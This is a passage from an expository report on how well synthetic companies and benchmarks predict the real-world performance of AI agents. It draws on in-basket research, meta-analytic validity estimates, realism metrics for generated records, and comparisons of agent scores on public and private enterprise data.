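Most tests of agents in synthetic organizations check for a correct answer or end state. In-basket scoring also recorded how people worked. Frederiksen (1963), in *Correlates of Factors in In-Basket Performance*, used a version set in an invented "Bureau of Business". He had identified eight patterns in the responses of 335 people, including students, army officers and federal administrators. People high on one pattern asked for information before deciding. People high on others postponed action or often involved their superiors. Two people could therefore handle a letter acceptably but receive different scores.

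Frederiksen gives a good reason for building such an elaborate setting. Some behavior is easy to get by asking for it, but the researcher wants to know whether it occurs unprompted. An agent asked whether it should check an unusual payment with the finance director will probably say yes. To find out whether it would do so on its own, a tester has to put the payment among other work without drawing attention to it.

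He also acknowledged how hard it is to validate a simulation. The obvious method is to show that relationships found in the simulation also hold in real life, but researchers who could easily observe them there would not need the simulation. He settled for comparing 115 administrators' in-basket scores with other information about them, such as their grade, interests and ability test results. Sensible relationships between the scores and this information would make the simulation more plausible, but would not show how well it predicts performance on the job.

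*Construct Validity of In-basket Scores* (1989) compared two in-basket tests designed to measure managerial abilities and found little agreement between them. A candidate who seemed good at delegating in one invented office might not seem so in another.

### What the correlations are worth

Psychologists have since compared results from many selection methods with job performance, often measured by ratings. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restate their 2022 estimates and update some of them. They do not list in-basket tests separately. The closest entries are work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, and assessment centers, in which observers rate candidates on several exercises, often including an in-basket.

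| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | |
| Assessment centers | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | |

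The figures are average correlations with overall job performance, after statistical corrections. About one setting in ten falls below the low end.

Most estimates fell largely because earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. Employers tend to hire high scorers, so researchers can't see how low scorers would have performed, which lowers the measured correlation. For example, if a test correlates at 0.33 with performance among all applicants and a firm hires the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.16. Researchers adjust the figure upward to compensate. But in about 80% of the studies, the people tested already had the job, and their employers had rarely used that test to choose them. The range of their scores was usually not much restricted, so the large adjustment was a mistake.

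The assessment-center figure later rose because ratings of managers turned out to be less reliable than Sackett and colleagues had assumed. To correct for unreliable ratings, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. An observed correlation of 0.225 would become 0.29 with the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues first assumed, and 0.33 with the 0.46 found for managers. The corrected figure estimates how well the test predicts true performance, so an employer who compares test scores with actual ratings will see a weaker relationship.

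Suppose 1,000 people apply and a firm hires the 200 with the best scores. If the test were worthless, about 100 of the 200 would be in the better half of the applicants. With a correlation of 0.33, about 137 would, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. With 0.54, the old figure for work samples, about 161 would. So a test with a correlation of 0.33 is useful to a firm that hires in bulk, although about 63 of its 200 hires would still be in the worse half.

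The same correlation is much less useful to a firm that chooses a single agent. Of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score would perform better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Differences in score would account for only 11% of the variation in performance, since 0.33 squared is 0.11.

Tests that more closely resemble the job do not always predict performance better. Job knowledge tests and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, predict it better on average than work samples, although the differences are small compared with the variation between settings. Sackett and colleagues find that the best methods are specific to the job, while general measures of ability and personality tend to do worse. An invented company could therefore look convincing but predict little if its tasks are not the ones a buyer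 needs done. A plain list of questions about the buyer's own procedures might predict more.

Predictive validity also varies widely around the average. For structured interviews, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Part of this variation probably reflects how carefully employers build their methods. Assessment centers, for example, predict better when the observers include both psychologists and managers. Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for studies of similar jobs, and note that a study in the employer's own organization remains valuable even when a large meta-analysis exists.

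### Agents are not job applicants

The human evidence shows that work in an invented office can modestly predict real performance. Applying this evidence to agents is harder, partly because there are so few agents to compare. With 115 people, an observed correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.48. With nine models, the number in Eon's comparison, the same correlation has an interval from −0.43 to 0.82, so the test could predict real behavior very well or be negatively correlated with it. Ruling out zero at that correlation would take about 36 models. Those models would also have to be independent of one another, and successive versions from one laboratory are not.

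Range restriction affects buyers of agents too. A firm usually considers only a few leading systems with similar scores. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may not help much in choosing among the strongest, just as a hiring test predicts performance less well among the people who passed it than among all applicants.

Human candidates also have experience that the test does not examine. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples suit only applicants who already have the relevant skills. Someone who has worked in offices and answers a fictional manager's mail sensibly has probably also learned not to forward a salary list. The tested and untested abilities go together because of how people learn their jobs. A model learns differently, so a tester can't assume that its abilities go together in the same way.

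Testers can partly check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard criteria from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires that scores on benchmarks meant to measure the same ability rise and fall together. Discriminant validity requires that the correlations also distinguish that ability from others. If two invented companies are both meant to test competence with business records, models that do well in one should generally do well in the other, and scores from the two should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores in geometry, for example. The two in-baskets in the 1989 study did badly on convergent validity, even though both were invented offices built for the same purpose.

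Practice can also make scores harder to interpret. The 1989 study found that brief training raised overall in-basket scores, as well as scores for two of the abilities measured, perceptiveness and delegation. The training may have made people better managers, but it may also have taught them how to handle an in-basket. A model's developers can give it far more practice, on thousands of generated tasks much like those in the test. That practice may improve the model's office work in general, or mainly its work in generated companies, and its score will not show which.

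Sackett and colleagues also distinguish maximum from typical performance. In US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer recorded each step on a checklist. Most people try hard when they are watched for a short time, so such a test measures their maximum performance. Their typical performance, averaged over a year, also depends on how much effort they usually make. Agents do not get bored, but a similar gap can appear if a vendor tests an agent with carefully tuned instructions and a generous budget, and customers then run it on a smaller budget.

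Agents are in one way easier to assess than people, because a firm can run the same agent repeatedly on copies of its own past work before relying on it. This would be the local study that Sackett and colleagues recommend, and it would cost much less than hiring a person to see how well they do the job. The firm would still have to work out the correct results and keep the agent from sending real emails.

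### The same dispute over AI benchmarks

The review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues contains both sides of the psychologists' argument. One of its recommendations is to measure only the intended ability. About 21% of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model that can solve the problem may still fail because of the format. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such side skills separately and allowing retries. This is the case for laboratory control, and it favors short, clean tasks over a simulated workday in which reading, searching, arithmetic and tact all affect one score.

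Bean and colleagues also make a recommendation closer to Brunswik's, that tasks should represent the whole range a benchmark claims to cover. Their example is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers, which have been difficult for language models. The problems are real in the sense that people wrote them for people, but their numbers are not typical of other work.

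Few benchmarks follow Brunswik's advice on sampling, and only 17.1% choose any of their tasks at random from a defined range. Constructed tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation, appear in 40.7% of benchmarks, and 28.5% use nothing else. These percentages depend on how reviewers classified each article, and two people reviewing the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out tests that companies published themselves.

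Bean and colleagues accept that a constructed test can be valid. They consider GSM8K, a set of problems written for the test, generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. Their first reservation is that models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data. Their second is that people sometimes cite the scores to show that models can reason logically in general, and the scores are much weaker evidence for that.

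Builders of a constructed test can examine how far its results apply to real use by comparing it with a more realistic setting. In the review, 31.2% of articles include such a comparison. Readers of the rest have to rely on other evidence or on how realistic the tasks look.

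## How do fabricated records differ from real ones?

The few comparisons of generated company records with real ones suggest that generated records reproduce the patterns their builders specified but tend to vary too little in other ways. Such comparisons are rare because the confidentiality that leads testers to invent companies also makes real records hard to obtain. Instead, builders often judge an invented company realistic because its records look right to them.

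### Three measures of the gap

Suppose that 60% of a real bank's transactions are cash, 30% are transfers and 10% are card payments. At an invented bank, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. (The figures in this example are made up.) Total variation distance measures how far apart the two mixes are:

TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i at the two banks. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. This means 30% of the invented bank's transactions would have to change type for the mixes to match. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no category in common.

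Amounts need a different measure, because most businesses have many small payments and a few very large ones. Researchers divide the 99th percentile, which 1% of payments exceed, by the median. If the real bank's median payment is $100 and 1% of payments exceed $2,000, the ratio is 20. An invented bank whose payments are spread evenly between $0 and $200 has the same median, but its ratio is about 2.

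A third measure is the share of activity that comes from the busiest fifth of customers. That share would be 20% if every customer were equally active. If each bank had ten customers and 100 transactions, the two busiest customers might account for 60 transactions at the real bank and 23 at the invented one.

### Why shuffled data pass these tests

Each of these measures describes one column at a time, so none can detect a broken relationship between two columns. Suppose a real bank's table has 50 card payments, all small, and 50 transfers, all large. If someone shuffles the column of amounts, about 25 card payments become large and about 25 transfers become small. The measures don't change, because the table still has 50 payments of each type and 50 of each size, but about half the rows now describe payments that the real bank never handled.

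A classifier two-sample test can detect differences between real and fabricated records. The researcher mixes real and fabricated rows, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on rows it has not seen. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random real row as more likely to be real than a random fabricated one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

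The result depends on the classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results. In the bank example no weights help, because card payments and small amounts are equally common in both tables, so the AUC is 0.5. A decision tree can check the type and then the amount, so it can pick out small transfers and large card payments, which occur only in the shuffled table. These make up half of the shuffled rows. The other half look just like real ones, so the AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

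The same thing happens with real datasets. In *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, Jie Zhang (2026) drew each column of four datasets independently, which destroyed every relationship between columns. The resulting data scored 0.978 to 0.998 on a widely used linear test, where 1 means indistinguishable from real data. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, distinguished it from the real data with an AUC of 0.956 to 0.995. Zhang credits Hudovernik and colleagues, among others, with finding this weakness in the linear test earlier.

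To find out how much of a difference comes from relationships between columns, Jie Zhang runs the boosted-tree test twice:

dep = AUC(real, generated) − AUC(shuffled real, shuffled generated)

The second test can detect only differences within single columns, so the remainder reflects differences in how columns relate to each other. For one generator trained on a census dataset, the first AUC was 0.607 and the remainder was 0.050. Comparing real data with other real data gave an AUC of about 0.503.

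A detectable difference may still be harmless. Jie Zhang also trained classifiers on generated data to find rare cases in real data. Destroying all the relationships lowered the classifiers' F1 score, which measures accuracy on those cases from 0 to 1, by 0.38 to 0.61. But the much smaller flaws in ordinary generated data did not predict how well the classifiers performed.

### An invented bank and a real one

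These tests need real records for comparison, which a fictional company usually lacks. Zhang and colleagues had such records for one of their seven SynthCorp companies, a bank, because they borrowed its table structure from a public dataset of about 1.06 million transactions from a Czech bank between 1993 and 1998. Their software simulated 200 clients for 120 days without access to the real rows.

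| Measure | Real bank | Invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions on weekends | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Share of amounts in round hundreds | 0.247 | 0.227 |
| Median transactions per account in 30 days | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Median amount, in Czech crowns | 2,100 | 934 |
| 99th percentile of amounts ÷ median | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| Busiest fifth of accounts' share of transactions | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Daily balances that reconcile | 100% | 92.3% |

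The weekend figures are the closest match, but they are weak evidence of realism. Weekends are two days in seven, so a generator that ignores the calendar will put about 28.6% of transactions on them. The real figure is similar because this bank booked transactions evenly on all seven days. Orders at Olist, a Brazilian online marketplace, are 25% lower on an average weekend day than on a weekday. The invented coffee businesses had almost no weekend difference, although a café's weekly pattern may well differ from an online marketplace's. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly patterns appear when the user requests them in the description. Otherwise, the software draws daily counts from a fixed range.

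The largest differences are in the three columns of transaction codes, where the total variation distances are 0.44, 0.45 and 0.37. Early in the simulation, the software wrote a codebook suited to a bank in 2026, with card payments as a routine category, but card withdrawals were rare at the Czech bank in the 1990s. The distances therefore partly reflect thirty years of change in banking, and a tester who wants a modern bank might prefer the invented mix. The faulty balances, however, are an error caused by the monthly payroll event starting from out-of-date figures.

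The real records are odd in places too. Their loan payments all leave out interest, whereas the invented loans follow a 16% repayment schedule. The real amounts also depart from Benford's law, a pattern found in many datasets in which about 30% of the numbers begin with the digit 1. Their average deviation is 0.024, above the usual 0.015 limit for conformity, while the invented amounts deviate by only 0.012. The invented bank would therefore look more realistic than the real one in a test based on Benford's law.

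The effects of leaving a pattern unspecified are clearer in the other six companies. At the logistics firm, the busiest fifth of customers account for 23% of activity, close to the 20% they would account for if all customers were equally active. In real data on purchases of consumer goods, the figure is 73%. The coffee businesses' receipts have tail ratios of 2.7 to 3.5, compared with 10.0 at Olist, because a menu of 16 items limits how much anyone can spend. At the largest coffee chain, 82% to 100% of each day's receipts from Day 8 onward are timestamped 6:00 a.m., so an agent asked for the chain's busiest hour could query the table correctly and still return an absurd answer.

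### Do the row values matter?

Zhang and colleagues argue that these differences matter little for their purpose. Most of their tasks require an agent to find the right table, work out what a business term means and write a query. They say the spread of values doesn't matter for this work as long as records link up across tables and columns match their descriptions. In other tasks, the agent has to detect a relationship that the software has built into the data, such as whether weekend discounts brought in more customers. The researchers accept that realistic values would matter more if someone used the simulation to make business decisions, such as how to balance competing goals in marketing campaigns.

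The argument is sound for grading, since a query that includes canceled orders is wrong whether the orders are large or small. But people also use values to catch their own mistakes. An analyst who counts every sale twice may notice that the total is implausible for a shop of that size. If the company's figures are already implausible, neither a person nor an agent can rely on that check. Requiring records to link up also assumes something about their values, because a misspelled email address can break a link between two systems.

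If most of the difficulty comes from documents and table descriptions, their realism matters most, and the invented companies' documents give agents an unusual amount of help. Zhang and colleagues found that 93% of the generated documents contain explicit fragments of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and that 91% of the facts an agent needs come with the exact name of the table, column or code involved. Someone writing a real memo might tell managers to leave staff drinks out of revenue without mentioning how the till records them. Memos that include a ready-made SQL filter are probably much rarer in real companies, because most people who write policies don't query databases.

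### Tuning a company to a realism score

Gruenbaum and colleagues had no real counterpart for Eon's companies, so they compared the shared company records with target statistics. Their scorecard has five parts, each scored from 0 to 100:

- The distribution of single fields, such as whether urgent support tickets are rare.
- Relationships between fields, such as whether larger customers spend more.
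- Timing, including working hours, weekends and the rush to close deals at the end of a quarter.
- Concentration, meaning whether a few customers account for much of the business.
- Text, including variety of vocabulary and whether a ticket's subject matches its body.

A separate program searches for known signs of fabrication, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps that advance in identical steps, and the same filler sentence on hundreds of records.

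The original generator had an average realism score of 61.8 across 23 companies, and the program flagged 55.2% of records. Gruenbaum and colleagues then revised the generator in passes, each time fixing what the two instruments rated worst. After the fifth pass, the average was 97.0, the lowest-scoring company had 92.8, and the program flagged no records. Later passes raised the average to 98.6.

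The developers tuned the generator to these instruments, so the higher scores mainly show that they fixed the faults they had decided to look for. Removing defects such as flat weeks and numbered surnames is a real improvement, but the scores are much weaker evidence about faults they weren't looking for.

Gruenbaum and colleagues took some precautions. Their automated tests score every change to the generator on a company built from a seed they never used during development, and reject the change if the scores fall. The scorecard skips any check for which a company has too little data, and reports how many checks it ran. After correcting some checks that were unfair to small companies, they rescored the original generator as well, so easier marking does not explain the gain.

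The separate seed protects against tuning to the quirks of a few companies, but not against tuning to the scorecard, because the same checks and targets apply to the new company. Independent evidence would have to come from something not used in the tuning, such as a new detector or the records of real firms. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger detector might distinguish their template-written text from human writing.

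The targets are a further weakness. Most come from Eon's own operational data or from published statistics, and some are estimated, and the developers label these. Targets from Eon's data describe the kinds of firm in that data, and outsiders can do little to check them. The scorecard measures agreement with the targets, as Gruenbaum and colleagues say, and not whether the targets are true, so a score of 97.0 does not mean that a company is 97% realistic.

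For the companies' internal databases, the boosted-tree test instead compares the generated rows with a shuffled copy of themselves. If the trees can tell the two apart, the columns are related in some way, but the test cannot show that they are related in the right way. A database in which large customers file fewer tickets than small ones would pass as easily as one in which they file more.

### What makes emails and documents realistic

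A set of emails can be realistic in some respects and not in others. Sutradhar and colleagues distinguish causal structure, statistical realism and pragmatic realism. Causal structure means that events lead to one another and that later messages fit earlier ones, or explain why they don't. Statistical realism covers features such as message length, reply time and variety of style. Pragmatic realism concerns what people accomplish with a message beyond its literal content. For example, a manager who replies "sounds good" to everyone may be committing to a plan and ending the discussion, and people may reject a proposal by not answering it.

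The WINSYN software is designed to reproduce only causal structure, and its developers have not measured how closely its emails resemble those of a real company. A good score on its questions therefore suggests that an agent can piece together what happened on a project, but is weaker evidence that the agent would understand what a colleague's silence means.

Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, apply the causal idea to files. They note that later files on a real computer often reuse, revise or cite earlier ones. If a generator writes each file separately from a description of the computer's owner, every file may look plausible without building on any other. Their software therefore plans how the files depend on each other before writing them. On an invented financial adviser's computer, a workbook of projected returns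 draws on a downloaded report, and several later spreadsheets draw on the workbook.

Builders can also borrow subject matter from a real company. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) bases its invented mailbox on themes and working relationships in the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The messages are new, so the mailbox exposes no private correspondence. It contains only 65 messages, 15 calendar events and 15 contacts, while many office workers receive 65 emails in a few days. Some tasks also involve names from the Enron affair, such as Raptor and Dynegy, which a model may know from its training data. A model is unlikely to know the names of a private firm's projects in this way.

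### Generated documents next to a real company's

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the few direct comparisons of fabricated and real records. The team, partly from the AI software company Onyx, generated about 500,000 messages and documents for an invented company in the same business. They compared these with some of Onyx's own records and with a collection of web pages. A model converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The team measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

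| Average similarity | Invented company | Onyx | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document and its ten nearest neighbors | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Two documents in the same topic group | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Two documents in different topic groups | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the invented company is closer to Onyx than to the web, and this is true in every row. The match in the first row matters most for search, because a document in the invented company has about as many close look-alikes as one in the real company.

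Sun and colleagues also expect company records to divide into topics more cleanly than web pages do, which would show up as a larger gap between the second and third rows. The gap is 0.20 at Onyx but 0.11 in the invented company, which is closer to the web's 0.09. They attribute the higher similarities to the model's difficulty in writing peripheral and off-topic material. They consider this harmless for testing search, since most search systems easily discard such material, but it may matter more when testing an agent that reads a whole channel to find out what a team decided. With only one real company for comparison, they cannot say how much real companies differ from each other.

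Without close guidance, generated documents are also repetitive. When Sun and colleagues had a model write 100 documents from only an overview of the company, a second model flagged over 40% as near-duplicates of another. Dividing the subject matter into narrow topics beforehand prevented most of this repetition. In the finished collection, timestamps that should look arbitrary still tend to be numbers like 123456789, and invented firms are often called some version of "ACME". Chat threads stay on topic, without the digressions, misunderstandings and interruptions of real ones.

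### How people and models write at work

Generated emails also differ in tone. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 emails written by people and by language models. The writers played a human resources officer in a game, with tasks such as refusing a new employee's request for a private office. A model rated each email's formality and empathy from 1 to 7, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. The language models' emails mostly scored high on both. People's emails varied much more, and some were curt or dismissive.

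Asking for a different tone was not enough to remove the gap. When Nguyen and colleagues told a version of Qwen 3 to rewrite emails with the lowest possible formality and empathy, it failed until they showed it human examples. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable according to the model. It was about 39 for people's curt, informal emails and about 16 for their other emails, so the curt ones were unusual even for human writing. However, the players were not real employees, and some of their irritation came from repeatedly failing the game. Colleagues who have to keep working together may be more polite.

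*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarizes similar findings that model-written text in general has a narrower vocabulary than human prose and expresses less negative emotion. Such text still appears to follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare. Generated emails could therefore pass a check of word frequencies even if none of them expressed annoyance.

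Researchers have little real office correspondence to compare with fabricated records. *Beyond checkmate* (2025), which pairs human emails with model-written versions, notes that recent email collections are scarce and often unsuitable. It uses Enron's emails, leaving out automated, forwarded and bulk messages and anything with an attachment. Those exclusions suit a study of writing style, but they remove much of what fills a real inbox. *SlopBench* (2026) bases its standard for email on Enron and for workplace chat on open-source projects' Discord messages. It cautions that these are norms for a type of writing and do not show what a person would have written for a particular task.

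### When people write, and to whom

A fabricated company can be unrealistic even when its individual messages are plausible. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play the people in two real email networks, one of 149 people at Enron and one of 1,104 participants in the IETF, a body that sets internet standards. Every three hours, each simulated person chose whether to reply, start a conversation or do nothing.

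Even with job profiles and 32 days of real email history, the simulated people started fewer and fewer conversations, and the traffic died away. The simulation also had the wrong share of two-way links, where both people write to each other. Its error was 0.44, compared with 0.17 for a version of the real network with its links randomly rearranged. Miao and colleagues revived the traffic by having 10% of the people send their real messages on schedule, but the others then wrote too much, perhaps because developers train models to be helpful and responsive.

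The best remedy was to take the timing out of the language model's hands. Miao and colleagues used a Hawkes process, a formula in which recent activity makes further activity more likely for a while. In the simple form they settled on, the rate at which a person becomes active at time t is:

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tₖ))

The first term, μ(t), is the person's usual rate for that hour of the week. The sum adds a boost for each earlier action, at times tₖ, where α sets the size of the boost and β sets how quickly it fades. This produces both quiet weekends and bursts of email. Compared with waking everyone at fixed intervals, this method cut the error in the weekend pattern from 0.55 to 0.05 and the error in two-way links from 0.31 to 0.11.

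Miao and colleagues estimated the usual rates and the boosts from past email in the networks they were imitating. A fictional company has no past email, so its builder would have to take these values from a real organization or guess them.

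## Do those differences change agents' scores?

Language models usually do much worse on a company's private data than on public data, even when the task is nominally the same. The most direct test would run the same agent in a real company and in a fabricated imitation of it, but such comparisons are rare. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey the simulated settings in which researchers train and test agents in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They find established methods for checking that a setting works correctly, but little research on whether it is faithful to reality.

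Most of the evidence therefore compares public data with private data. Fabricated records, like public ones, tend to be tidier than working records. But unlike public records, those of a newly generated company cannot have been in a model's training data.

### Questions to a company's database

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) collects older scores on this task: about 91% on Spider, which uses small public databases; 77% on BIRD, which uses somewhat larger ones; between 17% and 21% on Spider 2.0, which imitates business use; and almost zero on BEAVER, which uses private databases.

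*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a university, a research laboratory's computing cluster and the housing software of a residential facility. Its queries are ones that people had actually run, and graduate students and database administrators wrote the matching questions. One question asks about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms identifies buildings only by number, so the model has to look in another table to learn that Stata is building 32.

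The best result in the current version of the paper is 11.4%, from ReFoRCE running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. ReFoRCE is an agent that explores the database and takes a vote among several candidate queries. ReFoRCE scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0.

Private data does not account for all of that 51-point drop. Chen and colleagues took the Spider 2.0 figure from ReFoRCE's developers instead of rerunning the test. BEAVER's databases also have almost twice as many tables on average, and its correct queries are more than twice as long. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better on both benchmarks.

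More recent models still often fail at such work. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tested 15 models on a text-to-SQL project for a real enterprise. Only 25% of the runs in which agents delivered a system met all three acceptance criteria. The study covers one project, with no public counterpart for comparison, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the company's data.

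### Tables from an SAP customer

In *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by using the same task on public and private tables. A model reads a table and chooses a label for each column, such as "Amount Difference in Local Currency". The public tables contain sports data, and the private ones are 100 widely used tables from a customer of SAP, whose software many large companies use to run their business.

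The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sports tables | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| SAP tables, 200 possible labels | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| SAP tables, all 5,089 labels | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
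| Columns the customer had added | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second row has about as many possible labels as public benchmarks do, so the first drop comes mainly from the tables themselves. The next drop comes from giving the models the full set of labels. The last row covers columns that the customer added to SAP's standard tables. A model could hardly have learned about these columns from public sources. All four models date from 2024, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

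In an earlier study, *Mind the Data Gap*, Kayali and Tatbul (2024) found a smaller gap, with an F1 of 0.71 on private records from an event-promotion business and 0.89 on public tables. Arranging the labels in a hierarchy raised the private score to 0.85, which they describe as on par with public data. But they also began to accept some near misses within the hierarchy, so part of the gain may come from more lenient scoring.

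### Public and commercial code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) compares how more recent models perform on software engineering tasks from two sources. It has 731 tasks from 11 public code repositories and 276 from 18 repositories belonging to startups. In each task, an agent must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. People rewrote the task descriptions and added missing requirements, so neither set measures how agents cope with vague requests.

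The size of the drop depends heavily on which results one uses. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, an earlier account of the same benchmark, shows a much smaller drop than the paper does. Morph, a software vendor, copied newer results from Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2026.

| Model | Reported by | Public code | Commercial code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Scale AI | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
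| GPT-5 (high) | Deng and colleagues | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Deng and colleagues | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Morph | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |

GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks in Scale AI's earlier account, compared with 41.8% in the later one. The testers probably changed the settings for the public tasks in between. If GPT-5's commercial score of 15.7% comes from the older settings, it should be compared with the 23.3%, which makes the drop about 8 points instead of 26. The newest results suggest drops of 10 to 16 points for two leading models, with Muse Spark 1.1 at the low end. Because there are only 276 commercial tasks, each commercial score is also uncertain by about 2 to 6 points either way.

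The best commercial score rose from under 20% in 2025 to more than 43% a year later. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses code licensed from companies, reports 38.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it has only ten tasks and no public set to compare them with.

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of navigating enterprise code. They analyzed failures only on the public tasks, to avoid leaking the commercial ones, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

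### Separating the causes

A model may do better on public data partly because it has seen the data before. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested agents on fresh tasks from two groups of public projects. The best agent solved 22.96% of tasks from projects used in an older benchmark, SWE-bench, but only 18.89% of tasks from other projects, even though the other projects were simpler and had less than a third as much code. Familiarity is a likely explanation, although the tasks may also have differed in difficulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage into training data as one reason for abandoning that version of SWE-bench.

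Builders of a fabricated company can avoid this problem by generating a new one. Other causes depend on how they design the company.

Table size is one difference that affects scores. A typical SAP table in the comparison by Bodensohn and colleagues has 46 columns, and one in twenty has more than 343. Scores rose when they gave models fewer columns at a time. Asking GPT-4o about one column at a time, while still showing it the whole table, raised its score on the SAP tables from 0.27 to 0.52 but slightly lowered its score on the sports tables, from 0.91 to 0.89. Having to label many columns at once therefore explains a good part of the gap between the SAP and sports tables, but not all of it. Asking about one column at a time also raised the cost of one pass through the SAP tables from $4.37 to $53.85.

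Empty cells mattered much less. About 43% of the cells in the SAP tables are empty, compared with 7% in the sports tables. But when the models had the column names, their scores hardly changed even after the researchers removed every value. Reproducing the share of empty cells may therefore add little realism for this task, whereas shortening the tables could make the task far too easy.

Private data often come with harder questions, but BEAVER's queries can be used to partly separate the effects of the two. Chen and colleagues had only 254 real queries, from one month of records. They broke these into templates, such as a common way of joining tables, and recombined the templates into 8,874 synthetic queries on the same databases, each checked by experts. Some of the new queries require local knowledge, such as the number of the Stata building, some have a complex structure, and some combine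 the two. The figures below are ReFoRCE's average accuracy across seven models.

| | Simple query | Complex query |
|---|---|---|
| No local knowledge needed | not included | 7.2% |
| Local knowledge needed | 32.0% | 5.4% |

Among queries that need local knowledge, complexity lowers accuracy by about 27 points. Among complex queries, the need for local knowledge lowers accuracy by only about 2 points, but accuracy was already low and had little room to fall. The researchers wrote simple queries that don't need local knowledge as building blocks but left them out of the benchmark, so the results don't show how much the need for local knowledge lowers accuracy on simple queries.

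BEAVER also tested models with hints. Telling ReFoRCE which tables and columns to use, and how to join them, raised its average accuracy from 9.5% to 18.9%. Adding the local facts and a breakdown of the question into steps raised it to 25.9%. Even then, about three quarters of the queries were wrong, often because the model grouped or sorted the data incorrectly. Much of BEAVER's difficulty therefore comes from writing long queries, which would be hard on public data too.

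Models can struggle with unfamiliar conventions even when the company has documented them. SAP's query language, SIGNAL, closely resembles SQL. Bodensohn and colleagues gave models 200 requests to translate into SIGNAL. GPT-4o got 7% right without help, 27% with three examples, and 20% with the examples and the full documentation. SQL lets a query refer to grouped columns by name or number, but SIGNAL accepts only numbers. Of the 75 syntax errors that GPT-4o made with the documentation, 50 came from using names, although the instructions included a warning against this. The model's knowledge of SQL seems to have caused these errors. A test in a fabricated company that uses only standard SQL would not reveal this weakness.

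Benchmarks may also leave out material that helps agents in real companies. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) describes a method that condenses a company's past queries into reference cards for a model. The method helped more on the company's internal benchmark than on BEAVER, which lacks information about how people use the databases day to day. The effect on BEAVER was too small to measure with the test's 300 questions.

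### When the answer key is wrong

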